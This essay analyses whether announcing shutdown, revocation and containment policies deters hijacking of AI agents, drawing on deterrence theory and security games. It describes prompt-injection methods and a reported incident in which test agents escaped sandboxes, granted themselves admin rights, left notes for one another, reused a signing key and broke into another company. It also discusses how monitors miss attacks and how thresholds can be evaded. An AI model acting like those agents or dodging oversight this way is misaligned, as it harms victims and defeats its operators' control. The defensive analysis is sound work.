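# Publicly announced response policies as deterrents against hijacking AI agents

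## Hijacked AI agents and announced responses: the basic ideas

A response policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for what the operator of an AI agent will do when it detects that someone has hijacked or misused the agent. The operator might stop the agent, cancel its access to accounts, or leave it running with some of its powers blocked. The operator can keep the rule secret or publish it in the hope of deterring attackers, though publication may mainly help them plan around it. Which of these effects publication has is a question for computer security, but much of the relevant theory comes from criminology and the study of deterrence between states.

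### How agents come to serve an attacker

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools, accounts and data, with little human supervision of each step. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) lists running code, browsing the web, managing files and operating a computer among the usual tools. An agent that goes wrong may therefore do damage that a chatbot could not, such as deleting an inbox. Organisations are increasingly accepting that risk. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, observed in May 2026 that agents were increasingly part of mission-critical environments, and it issued guidance with five partner agencies on adopting them carefully. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), this was the first cybersecurity guidance from the "Five Eyes"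 intelligence allies to deal specifically with agents.

Suppose a company gives an invoice agent much of its accounts department's work. The agent reads the invoices that suppliers email, checks each one against an order, pays it from the company's bank account, and exports accounts data when a manager or auditor asks. Its powers are ordinary. An attacker could get the company's money or data by prompt injection, by stealing credentials, or, if they are one of the agent's users, by jailbreaking it.

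Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its operator. For example, someone posing as a supplier might put white text on the white background of an invoice, directing the agent to send all of this month's payments to a new account. Mahmood explains that this works because agents cannot reliably tell a trusted user's instructions from untrusted data. His main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, that came to light in mid-2025. The attacker sends an email that looks like routine business to a human reader. When Copilot processes the text, hidden instructions lead it to send the user's private data to the attacker's servers. Antivirus software, firewalls and file scanning did not help because the email contained only text. Mahmood also cites tests in which a US government centre for AI standards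 got hijacked agents to run code on a user's machine, copy out whole cloud file systems and send tailored phishing emails to everyone in a contact list.

Some models are much easier to hijack than others. In the simulations from *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), one current model switched off a crew's life support in all 15 episodes of one version of the attack, while another did not do so in any episode.

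An attacker who steals credentials does not need to fool the model. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, a Future of Life Institute submission to the US standards body, points out that agents commonly hold broad credentials that last indefinitely, such as access tokens, which computers accept in place of a password. Nobody has to approve each use of them, and nothing cancels them automatically if the agent starts to behave oddly. Whoever compromises the agent therefore compromises every account it can reach, which for the invoice agent means the bank account, the mailbox and the books. The thief might use the payment token directly, without going through the agent, or log in as an employee and give the agent orders that look legitimate.

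Prompt injection and credential theft are both forms of hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of an agent, or of the access it holds, and uses it against its operator's wishes. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and the person doing it may be entitled to use the agent. An accounts clerk, for example, might talk the invoice agent out of its rule against paying unapproved suppliers and have it pay his brother's firm. This is misuse, in which an agent's own user uses it for purposes its operator or developer forbids. The operator knows which account the clerk used, but it may know only a false name and a bank account number for whoever wrote a poisoned invoice, which limits what it can threaten.

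### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in an attack that involved one of the exchange's own AI tools. The theft may be the largest in financial history, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The FBI has blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea rejects the accusation.

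The operation began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers had by then learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and interviewed him several times for a job at a company that did not exist, including on a video call with its supposed chief executive. The coding test they asked him to download contained malware.

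Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports that on 20 October the attacker reached the AI tool through the second engineer's computer and used it to compromise the machines of two colleagues who worked on the wallets. One of these machines held a token for deploying software on Binance's systems. On 29 October the attacker used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious program, and in four minutes five of the exchange's internet-connected wallets sent out 233.46 million units of the currency XRP, followed by other currencies.

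In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the new element in the hack was the attacker's use of the victim's own AI. Segal regards everything else as classic technique: the poisoned download, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. He also called the hack the first large incident on the public record to raise the question of what hackers can do with the AI tools their victims already run.

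Segal's reading seems right, and it limits what the case can show. The attacker reached the tool through stolen access, and none of these accounts mentions prompt injection. They describe the tool only in general terms, so it is unclear how far it acted as an agent or how much of the work the AI did. The theft is good evidence of how valuable the access around a company's AI can be to an outsider, but much weaker evidence of how easily an outsider can turn an agent against its owner by prompting alone.

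### Shutdown, revocation and containment

Shutdown means stopping an agent, a group of agents or a whole model from running. It requires a switch that works and a person or system with authority to use it. Mahmood describes a case with no attacker, in which Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had an agent that began deleting her entire email inbox. It continued through repeated attempts to stop it, until she ran to her desktop computer and shut it down there. Mallah recommends that the software monitoring high-stakes agents be able to trigger a shutdown itself, because agents act faster than the people who would have to approve one.

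Revocation means cancelling the credentials, tokens or accounts that give an agent or a user access. If the company revokes the invoice agent's payment token, every copy of the token stops working, including a stolen one. Shutting down the agent would leave the stolen copy valid.

Containment leaves an agent or credential working but blocks some of what it can do. The company might let the invoice agent keep reading and checking invoices but block payments to new suppliers and all data exports. Some standing precautions impose similar limits. Mahmood describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent from sensitive systems, and the principle of least privilege, which gives it only the access its task needs. Those limits apply all the time, whereas containment as a response begins when the operator detects something wrong.

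Binance used more than one of these at once. The exchange said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had suspended deposits and withdrawals, a form of containment, and revoked the affected address's authorisation. Industry partners helped it freeze stolen assets. Muncaster reports that Binance later rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls and decommissioned engineers' credentials and tokens. But suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and AsiaOne reports that Binance had to devise new procedures for revoking authorisations while the theft was under way. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

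A response policy is meant to settle in advance how to respond to a hijacking. It pairs a response with a trigger, the event or threshold that sets it off. For the invoice agent, the trigger might be a payment above a certain sum to an unknown account, or an export of more customer records than any auditor has ever requested.

### Denial and punishment

Researchers who study deterrence distinguish two ways to discourage an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed or to benefit the attacker. A burglar who believes a safe is secure, for example, expects to gain nothing from trying to open it. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with a penalty afterwards, such as a prison sentence. If the burglar believes the threat, he expects to end up worse off than if he had not tried.

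Like the safe, shutdown, revocation and containment mostly limit what an attacker can take. Suppose a poisoned invoice leads the invoice agent to make a series of false payments, and the company detects the fraud after the second and shuts the agent down. The attacker gets no further payments, but he keeps the first two if they have settled. As Mallah notes, rolling back the agent cannot recall a settled transaction or a sent message. The attacker has lost the time he spent on the invoice, and the trick may become less useful if the company shares what it found. But nobody has identified or fined him, and he can send the same invoice to another company that afternoon.

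Denial can also matter after a theft. According to Constantin, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets by 3 November, roughly 45 per cent of the total. That is a large loss to the thieves, but it still left them with well over $3 billion.

These responses do punish a user who jailbreaks an agent through his own account, because he presumably wanted that account for other purposes too. A clerk who loses his access may also lose his job. Revocation doesn't punish an outsider with a stolen token, because it removes only access he was never entitled to.

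Anything harsher depends on other institutions. Binance said it was working with law enforcement to identify the thieves and bring them to justice, but that threat does little to deter thieves protected by a hostile state. Governments can make stronger threats. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes that the United States adopt a national deterrence strategy for AI, with credible commitments to impose economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences if a foreign state steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or attacks AI infrastructure. This is deterrence by punishment in the full sense, which no company can provide on its own.

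### What an operator can publish

An operator that announces a response policy can publish only the fact that it will respond, or it can also publish what the response is, what triggers it, or both.

The company with the invoice agent might say only that it monitors its agents and acts on signs of hijacking. An attacker would then know that the attack may fail. If the company adds that it will stop the agent and revoke its payment token, he can work out which gains are at risk. Revoking the token, for example, does nothing about data he has already copied. If the company also states that it does this whenever the agent pays a new supplier more than $10,000, he can stay under the threshold by writing an invoice for $9,900.

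An operator can announce part of its response policy and withhold the rest in a single strategy. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a detailed and largely classified internal policy alongside a public posture that is "concise and deliberately less specific". The proposal concerns governments facing other governments, so it applies to a company's agent only by analogy.

Published response policies can also be aimed at staff. Segal recommends that companies state in advance that they will not punish an employee who reports running something he should not have while job-hunting. Without that assurance, he thinks, companies should expect such reports to arrive late and incomplete. This assurance could lead to earlier detection, and it gives a hijacker no threshold to stay under.

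### The two rival claims

The case for announcing a response starts from the fact that it can deter only people who know about it. A secret response may cut an attack short, but only after the attack has begun. An attacker who knew that the invoice agent's payment token would stop working at the first suspicious transfer might expect too little from the attack to prepare it. By Constantin's account, the Binance hackers spent five months getting into employees' computers, and anyone considering that much preparation has reason to care how long the access will last. Supporters of announcement can add that a sound defence should still work when attackers know about it, which is one side of an old debate about security through obscurity.

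The opposing claim is that the attackers most worth deterring will use the announcement to plan around the policy. They will keep payments below the threshold, go after data if the policy protects only money, or take everything at once before the response can begin. Mallah warns that a capable agent with aims of its own could work out how an organisation monitors it and stay below the level that sets off an alarm. He is writing about misaligned agents, but a human hijacker could do the same, and would not have to work out the threshold if the company had published it. Serious attackers also expect some response even without an announcement. Thieves who rob a cryptocurrency exchange presumably know that it will try to freeze the money, so announcing this may change very little. A few attackers may even want to trigger the response, if their aim is to stop the company paying its bills.

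Both claims could be true of the same announcement. It might lead a casual fraudster to choose another target but save a patient one a week of probing. Which effect is larger would depend on who reads the announcement and whether the operator has published what triggers a response.

The Binance case is not enough to choose between them. The exchange said it had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026, so repeated failure evidently did not discourage that adversary. But nobody can count the attackers who considered Binance and left it alone, and the 57 cases don't show what an announcement would have added. No study appears to have directly compared attacks on AI agents whose operators announce a response policy with attacks on agents whose operators don't. The nearest evidence concerns computer intruders who saw a warning, thieves of phones and cars, kidnappers,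 and researchers paid to find security flaws, and applying any of it to AI agents is an inference.

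## What shutdown, revocation and containment take from an attacker

How much an attacker loses from a response depends on what he has already taken and what he can still reach afterwards. If a company stops its invoice agent after one false payment, it foils the attack. But if the attacker has already copied the supplier database and given himself a second login, stopping the agent mostly disrupts the company's own work. Announcing the response doesn't change what an attacker would lose, although he may overestimate it.

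### The Hugging Face incident

The fullest public record of these responses in use comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, and they went looking for the answers on other companies' computers. Nobody had hijacked them, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The incident is therefore not evidence of whether an announcement deters human attackers, but it does show how the responses perform against a fast and persistent intruder, which is what an operator faces once someone has hijacked its agents.

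The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software through a package server called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May the agents began leaving one another notes on this server and found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents then overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI discovered only then that the agents had made themselves administrators of the server. The company took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter limits.

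By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the others. From 11 to 13 July the agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on its production systems and download four private code repositories. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, after a separate alarm about attacks on its own systems.

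OpenAI's problem in June was deciding how to respond after the alarm. A response policy is supposed to settle that beforehand, but it still relies on someone or something noticing the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company caught the intrusion with AI models that sort through its security logs. But such monitors can miss many attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the 40 every time.

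### Four sizes of shutdown

An operator can stop one session, one agent, every agent of a kind, or a whole model. Some commercial products already offer several of these options. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can halt a request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, and then block the credentials the agent needs.

Suppose a poisoned invoice has hijacked the invoice agent. Stopping the session ends that run, but the invoice is still in the mailbox and the next session may read it. Stopping the agent prevents that, but also leaves honest suppliers unpaid. If the company runs twenty copies of the agent, the attacker can send the same invoice to another copy, so the company may have to stop them all. OpenAI is building tools for its own research that would let staff halt work by type of agent or by task.

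Shutting down a model stops every agent that runs on it. The company with the invoice agent can stop using a model, but usually only the developer can withdraw it from everyone. Even a developer may struggle to find every copy. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the break-in. On 29 July they found another version still running. If a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot shut the model down, because anyone can run a copy.

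Shutting agents down also doesn't remove what they have stored elsewhere. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server, including the signing key, which the server uses to mark access tokens as genuine. The new agents used the key to make themselves administrators again. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, and a human attacker could leave such material behind on purpose.

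### What revocation leaves working

Some tokens work until somebody cancels them, while others expire by themselves. PyPI, the public library of Python software, recommends a publishing method that issues a new short-lived token for each build, which it says minimises the impact of a compromise (PyPI, 2025). If the invoice agent's payment token lasts fifteen minutes, a thief who copies it has at most fifteen minutes to use it, even if the company never notices the theft. Expiry does much less against someone who controls the agent itself, because he can use each new token the agent receives.

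Long-lived credentials remain common. *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that 64 per cent of the secrets that leaked in 2022 were still valid.

Cancelling a token may not take effect at once. A large online service checks tokens on many servers, which may store earlier decisions about who has access, so a cancelled token can keep working until the service has updated them all. The security company Aikido measured this delay by creating Google API keys (the codes that programs use to access Google's services), deleting them, and sending several requests a second until none succeeded. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* gives a median delay of about 16 minutes over ten trials. Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". But Aikido also found that one other kind of Google credential stopped working in about one minute and another in about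 five seconds, so a service of Google's size can evidently revoke access faster.

A thief may also have used the original token to create further access. Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* describes intruders on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, who created new users with administrative powers and generated temporary credentials. Revoking the stolen key may leave those users and credentials in place. When OpenAI cleaned up its package server on 20 July, it had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made.

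Shared accounts make revocation more disruptive for the operator. OpenAI had given many of its research jobs the same credential for the package server, so cancelling it would affect all of them. GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) advises people who report a compromised token to consider replacing it before revoking it, to avoid breaking software that depends on it. This is sensible, but it gives a thief more time. If the invoice agent, the payroll system and the finance director all use one bank login, the company will hesitate before cancelling it. Giving each agent its own credentials makes prompt revocation less disruptive, and probably makes the threat of it more believable.

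### The routes that containment misses

Containment lets useful work continue, which makes it the easiest response for an operator to use on suspicion alone. But the operator has to know which routes to block. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server on 6 July, it blocked the paths the agents had exploited and restricted the requests they could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server.

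On 20 July OpenAI went much further, initially denying these research jobs all outbound network access and later removing the package server from that environment. Blocking everything and then restoring what is needed is safer than blocking known routes, because the operator doesn't have to guess the attacker's next move. But it also loses most of containment's advantages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training and says that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

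None of these measures recovers data that has already left.

### The race for leaked keys

The best measurements of how fast attackers and defenders move come from keys that developers accidentally publish on GitHub. GitHub counted more than 39 million leaked secrets on its site in 2024. These cases did not involve hijacked agents, so applying the timings to agents is an inference, but a leaked key works for whoever holds it, as a stolen agent credential does.

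In a 2020 test, the technology site Comparitech published AWS keys on GitHub. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports that the first attacker collected information about the account's servers, users and permissions in less than four minutes. The researchers then published a key with different permissions, and within a minute someone had used it to send over 1,000 requests to start the largest servers available. Amazon's automatic protections suspended that account immediately. Most of the attacks came within an hour of exposure.

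Attackers have been slower in other tests. In one, Entro Security leaked AWS keys, and attackers first probed them after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest, according to a summary by NHI Mgmt Group. The attackers then checked which AI models the keys would let them use.

GitHub's main defence is secret scanning. Companies that issue keys register the key format with GitHub, which searches public code for matches and sends them to the issuer. GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* explains that the issuer then checks the key and decides whether to revoke it, replace it or contact the owner. PyPI chose to revoke leaked tokens automatically. When it joined the scheme, GitHub (2021) said that finding and disabling a leaked PyPI token took "just a few seconds". The software company Sentry instead emails the owner and leaves revocation to them (*GitHub secret scanning notifications*,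 2025).

That choice probably decides whether a defender revokes a leaked credential before an attacker uses it. In a demonstration for Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*, an automated process revoked a GitHub token 12 seconds after its publication, sooner than any attempt to use a leaked key that the company had observed. People are much slower. In 2024, according to Socket, the Python Software Foundation's staff revoked a leaked token that gave administrative access to Python's own code within 17 minutes of hearing about it. That is quick for a human team but no faster than the average attacker in Entro's test.

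Many owners never revoke a leaked key. Truffle Security found more than 22,000 live secrets on the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket and reported them to users and issuers. Six months later, 80.9 per cent still worked. Leaked AWS keys were about four times as likely to be revoked on GitHub as on GitLab and Bitbucket. Truffle Security credits GitHub's scanning scheme, which seems the most likely explanation, although differences between the sites' users may account for some of the gap.

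Even automatic revocation misses some tokens. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, examined 3,714 PyPI tokens that had appeared in public and found 62 that still worked, which together gave access to 125 live software projects. Most of the 62 had leaked on GitHub, where the scanning should have caught them.

GitHub publishes how its scanning works, so its scheme provides some evidence about deterrence. Truffle Security planted decoy AWS keys on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket and counted attempts to use them. GitHub has the strongest public revocation scheme of the three, but its decoy drew 43 attempts in the first hour, while the GitLab one drew two and the Bitbucket one drew none in 48 hours. Truffle Security thinks this is because GitHub makes new code easiest to collect automatically, and some of the attempts may have come from researchers. A test this small can't show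 that the scheme deters nobody. But when a program can try thousands of keys at almost no cost, its owner has reason to keep trying even if most of them have already been revoked.

Secret scanning also works only on keys that appear in public. The Binance thieves got into engineers' computers, and someone who hijacks the invoice agent can use its payment token without publishing it. In such cases the operator has to detect the attack from the agent's or account's behaviour, which is slower and less certain.

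### OpenAI's response times

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published targets for responding to its own agents. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system flags concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

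About an hour could therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, even if everyone meets the targets. On 11 July a Hugging Face server processed a file that an agent had designed to expose the server's secrets, and only 26 minutes later the agents had posted working credentials on their shared message board. Dubach puts the campaign at about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of more than 160 an hour.

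Responding within an hour might still have prevented the worst of the break-in, because the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrative control across several groups of machines. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That judgement is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar attack, because OpenAI's investigators already knew what behaviour to look for.

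OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It told two members of Congress in September that it was building this capability, but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that people are still part of the process for now. Automatic shutdown would remove up to half an hour of human checking, along with the chance for someone to spot a false alarm. The published targets cover OpenAI's internal training and testing, and do not show how quickly a customer would notice that its invoice agent was paying a thief.

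### Bans and the price of another account

A developer that catches a user jailbreaking its model can ban the account. The user's loss depends on how much money, time and risk of exposure it takes to get equivalent access again. Someone with a free account may need only a new email address. Replacing the account is harder if the developer asks for a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity, and harder still if the old account had permissions that take months to earn. The accounts clerk who misused the invoice agent can get a replacement only from his employer.

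Bans take little from attackers who use other people's accounts, because the rightful owner loses the account and the attacker moves on to the next. OpenAI's agents had 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens, so revoking one would have left 13. Blocking internet addresses has the same weakness. Comparitech recorded requests from 547 different addresses in its test.

A banned user with enough computing power can also switch to a model with published weights and run it on his own computers, where nobody can ban him, though he might have to use a less capable model. Hugging Face's staff had to make a similar switch while investigating the break-in, because commercial AI models blocked their requests to analyse the attackers' commands. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, which has published weights, on their own computers.

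OpenAI and Anthropic both publish threat reports about malicious users whose accounts they have banned. Like Binance's count of the threats it stopped, these reports are evidence of disruption, not deterrence, because people who decide against trying leave no accounts to ban. The reports also don't reliably show how many banned users come back, because a company can't count those who return under a new name without being recognised.

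## How an announcement enters an attacker's decision

An attacker decides whether to attack before he knows how the operator will respond, so an announcement can deter him only by changing what he expects. Economists usually model such choices as a calculation of expected profit, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 paper on crime. Few attackers calculate so carefully, but the model helps identify which parts of a response policy could deter an attacker and which could help him.

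### The attacker's expected profit

Suppose someone is considering whether to send the invoice agent a poisoned invoice. Write d for the chance that the company detects the attack and responds. If it doesn't, he makes the full gain, V. If it does, he keeps only v, whatever he took before the response. He also loses r, which might include an account he valued, a method that stops working, or a fine. Preparing the attack costs him c in either case. His expected profit is:

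(1 − d)V + dv − c − dr

In a hypothetical case, an attacker gains $100,000 (V) if the company doesn't respond and $2,000 (v) if it does. He spends $5,000 (c) preparing the attack and loses a further $10,000 (r) if the company responds. If he thinks the chance of a response (d) is 0.5, he expects a profit of $41,000. At 0.8 he still expects to make $8,600, but at 0.9 he expects to lose $2,200. He breaks even when d = (V − c) / (V − v + r), which is 95,000 / 108,000, or about 0.88.

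That is a demanding standard for a monitoring system. In the test of Anthropic's monitoring described earlier, the monitors caught at most half of the simulated attacks on average.

An outsider whom nobody can identify may lose nothing when the company responds, which sets r to zero and raises the break-even chance to about 0.97. The speed of the response matters even more. If the attacker can take more than $15,000 before the company responds, he has covered both his preparation and his later loss, so he profits even if he is certain that the response will come. No announcement about detection can deter him in that case, and the company would have to respond faster or limit how much the agent can pay out at once.

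When an attack takes almost no money or effort to attempt and the attacker has nothing to lose, any chance of success is enough reason to try, as with the programs that try every key leaked on GitHub.

An attacker may also have other targets. If he could expect $5,000 from attacking another company, he would leave this one alone once he estimated its chance of responding at more than about 0.83. The announcement would then protect the company that made it, but only by displacement, the shift of attacks from a protected target to another one.

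### When publishing pays

The attacker acts on his estimate of d, while the company's losses depend on its true value. An announcement may raise his estimate, but he may also learn from it how to lower the true value.

Suppose the company stops 90 per cent of these attacks, but the attacker thinks it stops half. The table uses the same invented figures and assumes that the company loses whatever the attacker gains.

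| What the company publishes | Chance he believes | True chance | Profit he expects | Company's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.9 | $41,000 | $11,800 |
| Its detection rate | 0.9 | 0.9 | −$2,200 | None, because he stays away |
| Its detection rate and its trigger, which he learns to avoid | 0.8 | 0.8 | $8,600 | $21,600 |

Publishing the detection rate alone saves the company $11,800 if the attacker believes it. If the company also publishes the trigger, the attacker expects to gain $8,600, down from $41,000 when he knew nothing. But he still attacks, and the company loses nearly twice as much as if it had published nothing. An operator that judged its announcement by whether attackers had become more pessimistic would miss this increase in losses.

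Some readers won't be able to exploit the trigger. Suppose the announcement deters all of them, and the remaining, skilled readers attack and lower the true chance to 0.8. The company then benefits from the announcement if fewer than about 55 per cent of its would-be attackers are skilled. If skilled attackers can lower the chance to 0.5, each costs the company $51,000 on average, and the company benefits only if they make up less than about 23 per cent of would-be attackers.

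Those percentages assume that attackers had all underestimated how many attacks the company stops. If they already expected it to stop 90 per cent, the announcement would deter nobody new, and any help it gave them would harm the company with no offsetting benefit. An accurate announcement can backfire even if it contains nothing that helps attackers carry out an attack. For example, an attacker who believed the company stopped 95 per cent of attacks may decide to try one after it announces that it stops only 80 per cent.

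### Revealing where the checks are

An operator with few people to review alerts may not be able to watch everything its agents do. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) analysed a similar problem, whether the police should tell drivers which stretches of road they are patrolling. If the police are few and their positions secret, drivers may decide that the risk is small and speed on every road. If the police announce their positions, drivers will speed everywhere else, but they will at least slow down where the police are.

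In Lazear's model, announcing where police patrol works better than keeping it secret when the fine is larger than the benefit of speeding, but the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the share of road under patrol) is smaller. If there are enough police to make the expected fine exceed the benefit, secrecy works better, because drivers then obey the limit everywhere.

In this example, whose numbers are also invented, a hijacker can attack the invoice agent through false payments or data exports. He gains 100 if the company isn't watching the route he chooses and loses 50 if it is. He therefore loses on average by attacking a route when the chance that the company is watching it exceeds two-thirds.

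If the company can watch only one route and picks it by tossing a coin, each route has a one-half chance of being watched. The hijacker expects to gain 25 on each route, so he attacks both. If the company announces that it is watching payments, he attacks only the data.

Now suppose the company has enough staff to watch both routes on half of all days and one route on the rest, an average of 1.5. If it picks the single route at random and keeps each day's coverage secret, each route has a three-quarters chance of being watched. The hijacker would expect to lose 12.5 by attacking either route, so he doesn't attack. If the company announced each day's coverage, he could attack the unwatched route whenever there was one.

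The case for announcing is weaker for a company than for the police, because an announcement reduces attempts more than successes. When the company could watch only one route and kept its choice secret, the hijacker made two attacks, and on average one failed. After the announcement, he made one attack, which succeeded. The company suffered one successful attack either way, so the announcement only spared it from dealing with the failed one. Speeding is different because a speeding driver endangers people even if the police catch him. Lazear finds a related conflict in tax collection. When auditors are scarce, announcing what they will audit prevents more cheating, but secrecy brings in more money because the cheats they catch pay fines.

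Lazear also assumes that a driver's decision on one road does not affect his decision on another, but a hijacker may be able to switch targets. Suppose he can attack either payments or data, but not both, and the company can watch only one. If the company keeps its choice secret, he expects to gain 25. If it announces that it is watching payments, he attacks the data and gains 100 for certain. The announcement does not prevent an attack, and it quadruples his expected gain. The assumption that hijackers can switch is probably more realistic for AI agents, because someone who controls an agent can often use everything it has access to.

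A defender can also name an area without giving exact positions. Lazear notes that the California Highway Patrol announced over the July 4 weekend of 2004 that it would be looking for drunk drivers along the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and Nevada. Suppose a company has ten routes to protect and can watch three. If it secretly spreads its checks over all ten, each has a 30 per cent chance of being watched, which deters nobody in the example above. If it names the three it will watch, it protects those three. If it names four and says it will watch three of them, each has a 75 per cent chance of being watched, and all four are protected. The announcement also reveals that the other six are unwatched, so this too works only if attackers can't easily switch to them.

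### Publishing the odds and hiding each draw

A company can tell attackers how often it checks each route without telling them where it will check next. Game theorists have studied this as a Stackelberg security game. The defender first commits to a set of odds, and the attacker then picks a target knowing the odds but not the outcome of each draw.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems that rest on this idea. One determines where police at Los Angeles airport set up road checkpoints and send bomb-sniffing dogs, and the other assigns armed marshals to American flights. A terrorist who watches the airport for long enough may learn how often the dogs visit each terminal, but he still won't know where they will be tomorrow.

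The company need not watch each route with equal probability. Suppose the hijacker would gain 200 from data and 100 from payments, loses 50 on a watched route as before, and the company can watch only one route at a time. If the company chooses by coin toss, he attacks the data and expects to gain 75. If it chooses at random but watches data with a probability of 62.5 per cent and payments otherwise, he expects to gain 43.75 from either route. No other split leaves him with less. The company can publish these odds without revealing a better target, because both routes offer him the same expected gain. He still expects a profit, however, so the company needs more monitoring capacity to deter him.

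In theory, being able to commit never hurts the defender, since she can always commit to what she would have done anyway, and sometimes it helps a great deal. In one small game that Korzhyk and colleagues use, the player who can commit gets 1 when both players choose at the same time, but 2.5 when she first commits to playing each of her two moves half the time. One of those moves is always worse for her than the other, so without a commitment her opponent assumes she will never make it.

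Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, in many security games, the best odds to commit to publicly are also a sound choice if the attacker never sees them. In those games, an operator doesn't need to know whether attackers read its policies. The main condition is that anyone who can guard a group of targets can also guard just some of them. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes this condition as minor.

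The guarantee no longer holds when an attacker can hit several targets at once, such as a hijacker who redirects payments and copies the customer database in the same hour. In simulated games of this kind, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the best odds to announce were often not a sound choice against an attacker who couldn't see them. The theory also assumes that the defender knows roughly what each target is worth to the attacker and will keep to the announced odds.

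*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using these games to plan the oversight of AI. The company with the invoice agent could use them to replace its published threshold, which a thief can stay under by sending several small invoices. If it instead announces that its staff check a random one in five payments to new suppliers, whatever the amount, a thief who sends ten invoices has about an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked, so splitting the theft no longer gets him past the check. He may still keep whatever the agent pays before the first check, unless the company holds all payments to new suppliers for a day or two.

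The company also has to hide from the agent which payments it draws for checking. If the agent chooses which payments to send for checking, or can see which ones the company has selected, whoever controls the agent may also know which payments will be checked.

### Announced crackdowns on Belgian roads

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) begins with an example of why a crackdown might work. Out of 100 people, 50 would never commit a certain crime and 50 would commit it unless they were sure the police would catch them. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two groups apart. If they check people at random, nobody is sure of being caught, and all 50 would-be criminals commit the crime. If half of each group has brown eyes and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, only the 25 would-be criminals with other eye colours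 commit it. Most of this work is theoretical, but Belgian traffic police have tried something close to it.

Eye colour has nothing to do with crime here. The police simply need a division that people know about and can't cross.

In Eeckhout and colleagues' model, the best policy never needs more than two levels of enforcement, and the lower level can be above zero. They criticise Lazear's scheme for leaving the roads outside the announced area with no police. An operator following their advice would announce heavier checks on one route and keep some lighter, unannounced checks on the others.

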